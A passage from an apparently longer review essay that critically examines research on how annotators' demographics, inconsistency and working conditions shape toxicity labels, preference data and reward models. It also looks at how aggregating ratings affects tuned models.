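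In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used this dataset to test a set of measures of group agreement. They counted a conversation as unsafe for an annotator if that person found it unsafe on any criterion. In-group cohesion is Krippendorff's alpha among the members of a group. Cross-group cohesion uses nearly the same formula but compares members with outsiders. The ratio of in-group to cross-group cohesion is above 1 if members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

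Small groups can get a high or low ratio by luck. The researchers therefore shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators many times, left the judgments in place, and counted how often a random group produced a value as extreme as the real one. These are the combinations of ethnicity and gender that stood out, along with Latino annotators as a whole:

| Group | People | Alpha within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
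|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Latino annotators, men and women | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. White men agreed with one another more than with people outside their group, while White women agreed more with outsiders, so the overall figure for White annotators combines two different patterns. The nine Asian women agreed with one another hardly more than they would by chance, which is not very surprising for such a small group and such a broad label.

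These results are fragile. After Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected for running many tests, only the ratio for White men and the Latina women's agreement with outsiders remained significant. Nine White men are also too few to support conclusions about White men in general. Agreement was low even in the most cohesive groups, and the highest alpha in the table is 0.238.

Which groups look cohesive also depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues calculated the share of each ethnic group that chose the group's most popular answer. By this measure, White annotators agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did, although their alpha was among the lowest. The share does not correct for chance, so a group that calls most conversations safe will look united even if its members object to different ones. This may partly explain the result, because White men chose "safe" almost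 three times as often as "unsafe". Prabhakaran and colleagues note that alpha may correct too heavily for chance when one answer is much more common.

Region mattered more in their other dataset, D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 social media comments for offensiveness. In six of eight world regions, people agreed significantly more with one another than with outsiders. The largest ratio of within-region to cross-region agreement was 1.36, for Sub-Saharan Africa, where alpha was 0.142 among people in the region and 0.104 between them and outsiders. Location clearly affects what people find offensive, but most of the disagreement remains even at an alpha of 0.142.

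Some smaller groups in D3 had much higher ratios. People over 50 in China and culturally related countries reached 2.2, with an alpha of 0.137 among themselves and 0.061 with everyone else. People who identified as neither men nor women also reached 2.2, but there were only 41 of them worldwide. Each annotator rated one of roughly 130 batches of about 35 comments, so very few of the 41 can have rated the same comments.

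Homan and colleagues studied combinations of categories with a different method, multilevel models, which can estimate the effects of the person, the conversation and these combinations at the same time. They added annotators from India and the United States who had judged another 990 conversations, for a total of 252 people and about 101,000 judgments. Ethnicity and gender had strong joint effects, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Annotators from every ethnic group rated more harmful conversations "unsafe" more often, but the effect was especially large among Indigenous and South Asian annotators.

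The analysis includes the 104 people from DICES-350, so it is only partly independent confirmation of the GRASP results. Most of the 46 South Asian annotators were presumably in India, which makes it hard to separate ethnicity from country. The researchers also report that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous annotators, but there were only ten of them, so this finding depends on a few people at each education level.

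### Predicting one person's judgment

If people in a category judge alike, a model should predict their judgments better when it is given the category. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Each person rated about 22 social media comments, and most comments had five ratings.

Their basic model processed each comment with a shared language model and had a separate output layer for each annotator. They then inserted a layer for each demographic group between the two. In the age version, everyone aged 25 to 34 shared one layer and everyone aged 35 to 44 shared another. They built similar versions for gender, education and sexual orientation, using one attribute at a time.

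Extra layers give a model more parameters, which might improve its predictions even if the groups mean nothing. The researchers therefore built a third version, in which they randomly assigned people to groups of the same size. They compared the versions on F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that here weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally. For women, the average was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. For men, the averages were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. No difference was statistically significant for any group.

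This seems to conflict with other studies, which find average differences between groups in what they call toxic. Orlikowski and colleagues explain it with the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but many individual White annotators are not.

A simple calculation shows how quickly a group average loses its value. Suppose people in a group differ in how often they call comments toxic, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around the group average. If a person has already labelled n comments, a good estimate of their personal rate is roughly

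(5 × group average + n × rate in their own labels) ÷ (5 + n)

The group average counts as much as five of the person's own labels. If two groups' averages differ by 10 points, knowing the group shifts the estimate by 10 points for someone with no labels, 5 points for someone with five, and 2 points for someone with 20, which is about how many each annotator in the toxicity study had. Orlikowski and colleagues likewise accept that group averages can be a useful starting point when nothing else is known about a person.

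In a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested predictions for annotators who were not in the training data. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or safety (DICES-350). They tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings, using the kind of output layer that reward models have. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (race, age, gender and education), ID number, or both.

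For new texts labeled by familiar annotators, the demographic line improved predictions a little, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID didn't substantially improve them further. For new annotators, demographics barely improved predictions over the text alone.

The researchers suspected that the model was using the demographic line to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits. To check, they compared people whose combination of attributes was unique with people who shared a common one. The gains were largest for the unique profiles, with no consistent gain for the common ones.

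This is good evidence that the models learned about individuals rather than groups. It is weaker evidence that the groups have nothing in common, because a tuned 8-billion-parameter model could miss a small pattern that a larger dataset would reveal. The follow-up also covered only four attributes, which did not include politics or religion.

### Studies in which demographics help

Several newer papers reach more favourable conclusions. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that single attributes are too coarse, so they use seven or eight together, including political ideology. Their method turns each annotator's profile into a list of numbers. During training, it moves two lists closer together when the annotators give a comment the same label and further apart when they disagree.

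On a hate speech dataset, their model reached an F1 of 0.725, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate output layer for each annotator and no demographic information. On toxicity labels from the same source as the 2023 study, the scores were 0.645 and 0.543. Just adding the attributes to the input gave 0.687 on the hate speech dataset and 0.616 on the toxicity labels, so most of the improvement did not depend on the new method.

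Zhang and Çöltekin blame the 2023 null result on the separate output layers, which cannot learn much from about 20 labels each. That is plausible, so the 2023 study may have underestimated what groups can contribute. But their own test may overestimate it. They split the data by text, and the numbers they report imply that at most one annotator in the hate speech test was missing from the training data. With seven attributes, many of these annotators probably had a unique profile, which a model could again have used to identify them individually. None of their models had an ID number in the input, so the comparison cannot rule this out. In the toxicity test, about a third of the annotators were new, but the paper gives no separate score for them.

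*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with several small networks, called experts. For each judgment, the model uses two or three experts, selected based on the text, the annotator's demographics and a learned description of the individual annotator. People with similar backgrounds can therefore share some experts without sharing all of them.

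The model did best on the toxicity, offensiveness and doctor-patient communication datasets, three of the five tested. A tuned Llama model did best on safety, where demographics had little influence. On politeness, the model at best matched the others. In four of the datasets, between 85 and 92 percent of the test annotators also appeared in the training data, so learning about individuals could explain much of the model's success there.

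The toxicity result is harder to dismiss. Only 40 percent of annotators overlapped, and the model had the lowest error in every demographic group. The 17,172 annotators had 2,535 different demographic combinations, or about seven people per combination on average, so the profiles were also less likely to identify individuals. But the comparison models differed in architecture as well as in how they used demographics, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each.

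In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) tried to find when annotator demographics improve a model's predictions. They split a hate speech dataset into training and test data in 1,400 random ways, always testing on new comments and new annotators. For each split, they compared a model given only the text with one also given demographics. They scored the models by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks hateful comments above others, where 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

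Including demographics tended to improve predictions when annotators mostly agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments. A plausible reason is that group patterns are easier to learn from consistent labels, and there is more variation for demographics to help predict when annotators disagree. It also helped to have more training data and the same demographic combinations in the training and test data. In a favourable case, real demographics raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled demographics lowered it slightly. In an unfavourable case with the same modelling approach, AUC was 92.3 with or without demographics.

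Cai and Zafarani also designed a model that uses demographics mainly when the text alone leaves it uncertain. With one of the language models they tried, this raised AUC from 87.1 to 87.4 on the hate speech data. On a smaller dataset of offensiveness ratings by 262 people, it raised AUC from 71.6 to 75.7. Adding demographics directly gave 73.9, so the way a model uses demographics can matter as much as having them.

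| Study | How demographics entered | Test annotators also in training | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | One attribute at a time | All | No better than random groups |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Four attributes together | All | Small gain, much less than from an ID |
| Same study, second test | Four attributes together | None | Almost none |
| Zhang and Çöltekin | Seven or eight together | Nearly all, or about two thirds | F1 higher by 0.10 to 0.12 |
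| Xu and colleagues | Several together, plus the individual | 40 to 92 percent | Lowest error on three of five datasets |
| Cai and Zafarani, hate speech | Several together | None | AUC between unchanged and 1.3 points higher |

Combining attributes may help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues combined them and still found almost no effect for new annotators. Whether the model has seen the annotators before seems to matter more. Clean tests on new annotators show effects from zero to about one AUC point, while the large gains come from tests in which the model had already seen most of the annotators.

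Demographics would be most useful for people whose judgments a developer has never collected, which includes nearly all users. Even a small gain could be worth having across many millions of people. But even in the studies that favour using demographics, two people with the same profile get the same prediction for the same text, so the results don't show that those two people would agree.

All these studies concern labels such as "toxic", "polite" or "unsafe". Even when the texts were chatbot conversations, annotators judged each one separately instead of choosing between answers. Insults often target a demographic group, so identity probably matters more for judging them than for choosing between a long answer and a short one. But it may matter just as much for choosing between answers about religion or policing. The evidence on chatbot answers also suggests that people in the same category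 disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured alphas of 0.33 to 0.44 within demographic groups, and in Meta's five-country survey each country had people near both ends of the value scales.

### Judgments that may not be preferences

Some of the disagreement within a group arises because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. If people change their answer 20 percent of the time, two people with identical tastes will also disagree 20 percent of the time.

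In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many responses in preference data are not preferences. They draw on decades of survey research. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers, apparently because they had no opinion and wanted to be cooperative. Later experiments showed that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, they judge a treatment described as having a 90 percent survival rate differently from one described as having a 10 percent death rate.

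Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM. They found 44 cases in which a person rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least twice, with scores that differed by 15 points or more out of 100. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four types:

| Type of response | Example, with the ratings it received | Cases | Suggested treatment |
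|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" (10, 50 and 100) | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms it on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model (87 and 54) | 14 | Ask a better question |
| Measurement artifact: the person is confused or careless | A reply that only repeated the prompt (47 and 1) | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
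| Genuine preference that has not settled | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection (63 and 85) | 1 | Keep |

The proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They could not ask people what they had been thinking, so they mostly inferred the type from the content. They classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. But PRISM participants often rated several replies side by side, on a slider that showed no number. They may have had good reason to score a bland greeting low next to a friendlier one and high next to a strange one.

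It is also unclear how common such reversals are. The paper reports that 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical prompts in PRISM, or 20 percent, had ratings at least 15 points apart. But the answers were identical in only 65 of those pairs, and rating different answers differently isn't inconsistent. An appendix gives a rate of 55 percent, based on 43,933 pairs that met the same threshold for prompt similarity. Most of these are probably pairs of different models' answers to a single prompt, since 8,011 opening prompts with up to four answers each would yield up to about 48,000 such pairs. The claim that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent more than half the time probably has the same problem.

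The researchers tested how sensitive ratings were to wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs equivalent. Ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

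For the other four pairs, the researchers decided which prompt should count as more harmful. In 8 percent of cases, people rated the supposedly milder prompt as worse by more than 15 points. Again, much depends on which prompts count as equivalent, which a single researcher decided. In one of the equivalent pairs, both prompts ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one adds "without exploiting them". In a pair about self-injury, the researcher treated a similar statement of harmless intent as a meaningful difference.

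Consistency tests also miss some failures. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent and still disagree about most answers, even if they would agree once they knew what the question meant. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend detecting such cases by interviewing annotators or comparing how groups respond to particular items. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement, whereas separate rewards for the two annotators would make it permanent.

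### Filtering out noise without filtering out minorities

If some responses contain only noise, a developer may want to remove them, and Ghafouri and colleagues tested what this would do to harm ratings in PluriHarms. They first had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

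They split the annotators at the median for consistency, and the more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, using a rating of 50 as the threshold. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts.

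The figure may be too high. According to an appendix, 17 prompts changed when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Together these would be about 18.6 percent of 150 prompts. If the figure is that sum, removing the inconsistent half changed only about 11 percent of prompts. Some prompts close to the threshold would probably also have changed if a random half of the annotators had voted, but the simulation did not test this.

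A more basic problem is that the measure does not test whether people give the same answer twice. One theme might have a mild, a moderate and a severe prompt about violence, and another might have three harmless prompts about business. A strict annotator gives 100 to every violence prompt and 0 to the rest, while a lenient one gives 100 to the severe prompt and 0 to everything else. Even if both would repeat every rating exactly, the strict annotator's inconsistency for violence is 0 and the lenient one's is 2, which the researchers would read as more erratic than random.

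The lenient annotator merely distinguishes between prompts grouped under the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent people are biased towards permissive judgments, but people with permissive views may just look inconsistent on this measure. A developer who filtered annotators by this measure could remove one side of a disagreement and believe the remaining data were cleaner.

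The filter does not seem to target any demographic group. Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics and several other traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. But the analysis covered only 97 annotators, and the researchers acknowledge that it could have missed small effects. A filter can also remove a minority opinion held across all demographic groups, and checking the remaining annotators' demographics would not reveal the loss.

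Filters based on agreement with other people are riskier because, as with screening tests, someone with consistent but unusual tastes can look careless. For the safety study, Homan and colleagues flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same response, or took an unusually short or long time. They inspected each flagged person's responses before removing anyone, and excluded 31 people. Manual inspection reduces the danger, but someone still has to decide which unusual patterns are reasonable.

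Repeating questions is a fairer way to test annotators, because those who consistently hold a minority view still pass. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of the items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would also show how much of the disagreement within a demographic category is noise. It would still be wise to check the opinions of annotators who fail before dropping them. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering leads to better reward models.

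### Annotators under strain

People may also answer differently because of their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress could change which answers annotators prefer. For example, someone who has spent weeks labelling distressing material might come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

Ordinary lapses tend to cancel out over many labels, but a shift that affects many annotators in the same direction does not. Suppose annotators choose the warmer of two answers 50 percent of the time when rested and 70 percent of the time when strained. If they produce 60 percent of the labels under strain, the pooled rate is 62 percent, and the reward model learns to score the warmer answer 0.49 higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the estimate of that gap more precise but does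 not remove the gap.

The paper presents a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but does not measure annotators' stress or its effect on their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from people who compare answers. Preference datasets also rarely record workload, breaks or what someone labelled earlier in the day. The proposed audit would look for an emotional style in public models' answers, but even a clear finding would not prove that strained annotators had caused it.

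Working conditions often differ between countries and contractors, and their effects can be mistaken for demographic differences. If annotators in Nairobi moderate violent videos in the morning and compare chatbot answers in the afternoon, while those in London only compare answers, a difference between the two groups could come from the work schedule rather than from Kenyan or British preferences. Researchers could check for this by recording annotators' hours and previous tasks alongside their age and nationality.

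## What changes when a different group supplies the ratings

Researchers have looked for annotators' influence on models in two ways. Some audit finished reward models to see whose opinions the scores resemble. Others have different groups of people rate the same answers, tune a model on each group's ratings and compare the results. Audits are cheaper and cover more models, but only the second method can show that differences between models were caused by who rated the answers.

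### Reading opinions from reward scores

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. One asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Each reward model scored every option as an answer to the question, and Elle turned the scores into probabilities with the formula that language models use to choose words, at a temperature of 1. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Elle then compared the probabilities with the share of each demographic group that had chosen each option. When the options have a natural order, the match on one question is

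1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

where the distance is how much probability one would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other, multiplied by how many steps it has to move. A perfect match is 1.

How closely a reward model matched a group depended mainly on the reward model. In a similar comparison using PRISM, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. But the groups ranked in a fairly similar order across the seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The best-matched groups included people from the American South, people with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

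Part of this pattern may come from how the match is measured. A reward model that scored all options equally would still match some groups much better than others. Suppose a question has four ordered options. If a group's answers split 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent, the match with equal probabilities is 0.95. If they split 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent, it is 0.64. People with strong political or religious views probably agree with one another more on many survey questions, so they would appear poorly matched to any reward model whose scores are close together.

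Elle also tried to steer the reward models with demographic prompting, which asks a model to answer or judge as a member of a given group would. Some prompts contained a one-line biography, some told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, and some stated the trait as a survey question with its answer. The effects were statistically significant but very small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and the scores usually matched a group better without the prompt. So a developer probably can't make up for missing annotators by prompting a reward model of this kind to judge as those annotators would. Elle ran these tests in 2024, however, and newer reward models may follow such instructions better.

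### Agreement with real ratings

Survey opinions are only an indirect guide to which chatbot answers people like. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead used PRISM participants' ratings of answers. For nine reward models, they calculated how often the scores ranked two answers in the same order as the participant did. They then measured the gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

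| Attribute | Gap between best- and worst-matched group, across the nine reward models |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 points |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |

The gap for religion is probably inflated. The more groups there are and the smaller they are, the further apart the highest and lowest agreement rates will be by chance. PRISM's four Sikhs, for example, rated only about 130 pairs of opening answers, so chance would typically move their agreement rate by about 4 points. The significance tests also appear to treat every pair as independent, although many pairs come from the same person ranking the same four answers, so the tiny p-values overstate the evidence.

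A reward model can also match one group's ratings more often than another's even when it captures both groups' preferences perfectly. If one group contradicts its own preferences in 20 percent of ratings and another does so in 30 percent, the model will match 80 percent of the first group's ratings and 70 percent of the second's. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, and some groups may have asked questions whose answers are harder to tell apart, which could lower agreement too.

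In a second test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group and compared the answers' scores. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Christian ones −6.94 and Buddhist ones −7.23. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.9 gap between the non-religious and Buddhist averages would mean a 71 percent chance that an annotator prefers the non-religious answer. Answers written as a non-binary person also scored lower than those written as a man or a woman. But GPT-4o wrote all of these answers, so the Buddhist answers may have scored low only because GPT-4o writes stiltedly when answering as a Buddhist.

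Li and colleagues also propose a repair, called Fair Reward Modeling. They took pairs of these answers with very different scores and trained the reward model to score them alike by minimizing

(1 − λ) × average of (r(answer 1) − r(answer 2))² + λ × (size of the change in the parameters)²

where λ sets how firmly training holds the reward model to its original parameters. At λ = 0, a reward model that gave every answer the same score would be ideal, so the second term is essential.

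Li and colleagues tried this on two small reward models. The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other, while accuracy on standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning fell by 3 to 11 points. Some of the narrowing could come from the models ranking answers less accurately, because a reward model that ranked answers at random would agree with every group half the time and show no gap. However, they also report that agreement rose for groups that had been badly matched, which random ranking would not achieve. It is less clear that these groups want equal scores. A Muslim user who asks about a moral question might prefer a reward model that favors a Muslim perspective to one that favors none.

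### Other explanations for the same pattern

Li and colleagues suggest that gaps by location and ethnicity arise because annotators are unevenly spread around the world, and that gender gaps are smaller because men and women supply similar amounts of data. This explanation is a guess, because they had no demographic data on the annotators behind the nine reward models. One of the seven reward models in Elle's audit, Starling, was trained on AI feedback, which makes it even harder to connect the common pattern to the people who judged answers.

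Reward models also differ in the prompts and candidate answers their annotators see, and annotators can't pass on a preference for religious answers if they never see any. The base model, the language model that developers turn into a reward model, matters too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The models scored possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while the Llama-based ones favoured words about individual goals, such as "success" and "capability".

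One developer used the same preference data to train two reward models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". An auditor who knew nothing about the base models might have concluded that the developer had hired more individualistic annotators for one of the reward models.

The difference existed before anyone added preference data. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that ordinary Llama and Gemma models give to the same words. They also used the algebra behind DPO to work out which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. That reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes they tried, and the gap generally grew with size.

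They also trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings, and the difference was repeatable and lasting. The tests used one-word answers to odd questions, which is far from normal chatbot use, so it's uncertain how much this affects a long answer about, for example, a lease. Still, the difference means we can't infer annotators' values directly from a reward model's scores.

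### Changing only the raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the more direct experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, producing 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a pool of 1,761, and about three people rated each one.

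All the prompts were about gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". Wizard-Vicuna-7B, an open model without safety filtering, generated the answers and was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Raters therefore probably saw a wider range of values than they would have in a model's default answers.

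Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because if a woman had a 50 percent chance of calling an answer toxic, an otherwise similar man would have a 45 percent chance. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 44 percent higher for Black participants than for White ones and 27 percent higher for conservatives than for liberals. If White participants and liberals had a 50 percent chance of giving a higher rating, Black participants would have a 59 percent chance and conservatives a 56 percent chance. Living in Germany made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

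Participants within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black ones, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.38 among both men and women. Ali and colleagues report these figures only for toxicity, so it is unclear how much people in each group agreed about emotional awareness.

The researchers then built two datasets for each comparison, with the same number of ratings from each group, and used DPO to tune seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each dataset. GPT-4o-mini rated the toxicity of the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 and judged whether each answer showed emotional awareness. The table shows the differences averaged over the seven models.

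| Ratings used for tuning | Quality | Difference in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

Tuning GPT-4o-mini on liberals' ratings led it to label about five more answers in 100 as emotionally aware. The differences are small but noticeable, and the researchers had chosen qualities on which each pair of groups was already known to differ.

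Changing who rated one quality had no detectable effect on the other. Tuning on women's rather than men's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness (p = 0.86), and tuning on the liberal and White datasets did not significantly change toxicity (p = 0.50 and 0.88). The toxicity result is a little surprising because in another of the paper's experiments, tuning on emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity by about 0.15, so a dataset that increases emotional awareness more might be expected to reduce toxicity further. The differences between groups may be too small for this effect to show.

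Equal-sized datasets and identical prompts rule out many explanations that an audit leaves open, but not chance differences in who signed up. The 138 Black participants supplied only 690 ratings of emotional awareness. In each comparison, all seven models learned from the same two datasets, so if those 138 people had unusual tastes, all seven models would reflect them.

A useful check would be to tune models on ratings from randomly formed groups of the same size, as Orlikowski and colleagues did when they predicted toxicity labels. If random groups often produced differences of 0.04, the demographic results would mean little. Ali and colleagues did not run this check, but they did measure the tuned models' general knowledge, which was unrelated to the ratings. One model's accuracy rose by 4.5 points after one tuning run and fell by 5.5 after another. Small tuning runs can evidently change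 a model in ways unrelated to anyone's values.

### Why lenient raters might produce a worse score

Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it. Women rated the answers as more toxic than men did, and models tuned on women's ratings were less toxic. In all three comparisons, models tuned on the stricter group's ratings scored better.

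A rater's general strictness shouldn't matter much to DPO, because DPO learns from comparisons. Ali and colleagues formed each training pair by accepting the higher-rated answer and rejecting the lower-rated one. Adding a point to every rating doesn't change the order, unless the ratings reach the top of the scale.

Suppose three answers to one prompt are warm, lukewarm and cold, and a strict rater gives them 4, 3 and 2. A rater two points more lenient would give 6, 5 and 4, but the scale stops at 5, so the ratings become 5, 5 and 4.

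| Possible training pair | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Warm over lukewarm | Yes | No, because they tie |
| Warm over cold | Yes | Yes |
| Lukewarm over cold | Yes | Yes |

In the strict rater's data, the lukewarm answer beats the cold one and loses to the warm one. In the lenient rater's data, the lukewarm and warm answers both beat the cold one, but neither beats the other, so tuning on that data would push the model away from cold answers but not from lukewarm towards warm ones.

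Pairs that combine different people's ratings could add to the problem. Each participant rated only five randomly drawn answers, so different people usually would have rated the two answers to a prompt. A lenient person's 4 for a cold answer can outrank a strict person's 3 for a warm one, even if both people prefer warm answers. A group whose members vary a lot in strictness would produce more of these reversals than one whose members are equally lenient.

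Ali and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. They attribute the results to fundamental differences in how groups evaluate harm and emotional quality. A simple first check would be to count the ties in each group's data. Another would be to adjust for each person's strictness before forming the pairs and see whether the difference between the tuned models shrinks.

GPT-4o-mini's scoring standards could also explain the reversal. If Black participants saw emotional awareness in answers that GPT-4o-mini scored as lacking it, a model that had learned their preferences perfectly would get a lower score. Ali and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85 percent agreement. This suggests the scores are reliable in obvious cases, but differences of 4 or 5 points could easily come from the kinds of answers in the other 15 percent.

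The experiment shows that changing the group of raters can change a model. It doesn't show whether people are better off with a model tuned on their own group's ratings, because no one asked the Black or conservative participants to rate the tuned models.

The results may also be specific to this kind of material. Offensive prompts about gender are a natural place to look for differences between men and women, and answers about rent or spreadsheets might show none. Both countries are rich and Western, and only 46 participants were over 60. The tuned models were also "uncensored" versions without the usual safety behaviour, so they had more toxicity for tuning to remove than a typical commercial model has.

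### Merging the ratings

Ali and colleagues also tuned models on toxicity ratings from all the raters and varied what they did when raters disagreed. The changes in the table are relative to the untuned models. The label counts follow from the dataset's size and how often raters disagreed, which was on about 85 percent of answers.

| Treatment of disagreement | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
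|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote reduced toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between using men's and women's ratings. How a developer combines ratings could therefore matter more than the raters' gender, at least for this task.

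However, the researchers did not use datasets of equal size in this experiment. They acknowledge in their supplement that requiring full consensus leaves fewer examples, and keeping every rating provides about 20 times as many labels. The poor result for unanimous answers could be due mostly to the smaller dataset.

Averaging and majority vote are easier to compare because both leave one label per answer. Averaging did much better than majority vote and nearly as well as keeping every rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But averaging doesn't keep minority views as separate opinions either, so preserving those views cannot be the main reason it did better than majority vote.

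A simpler explanation is that majority voting discards information. If three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and the procedure picks one of the three ratings at random. Averaging uses all three and gives 2.7, which rounds to 3. With about three raters and five possible ratings, cases without a majority must have happened often, which would explain why majority vote did hardly better than using one person's rating.

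The choice of scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 when the researchers merged it into three points, and 0.198 when they reduced it to agree or disagree and dropped neutral ratings. Coarser scales create more ties, so this result is compatible with the idea that lenient ratings weaken training by giving too many answers the same score. But dropping neutral ratings also removes data.

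The training algorithm also mattered. When the researchers tuned models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. Both methods used datasets of the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the gap. Two companies with the same annotators could therefore end up with quite different models if they used different algorithms.

### Traits in neutral conversations

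Ali and colleagues had people rate toxicity, and the tuned models differed in toxicity. Less obviously, annotators' opinions might also pass into a model through their judgments about something else. For example, a model tuned on British people's ratings of recipes might end up with British views on immigration.

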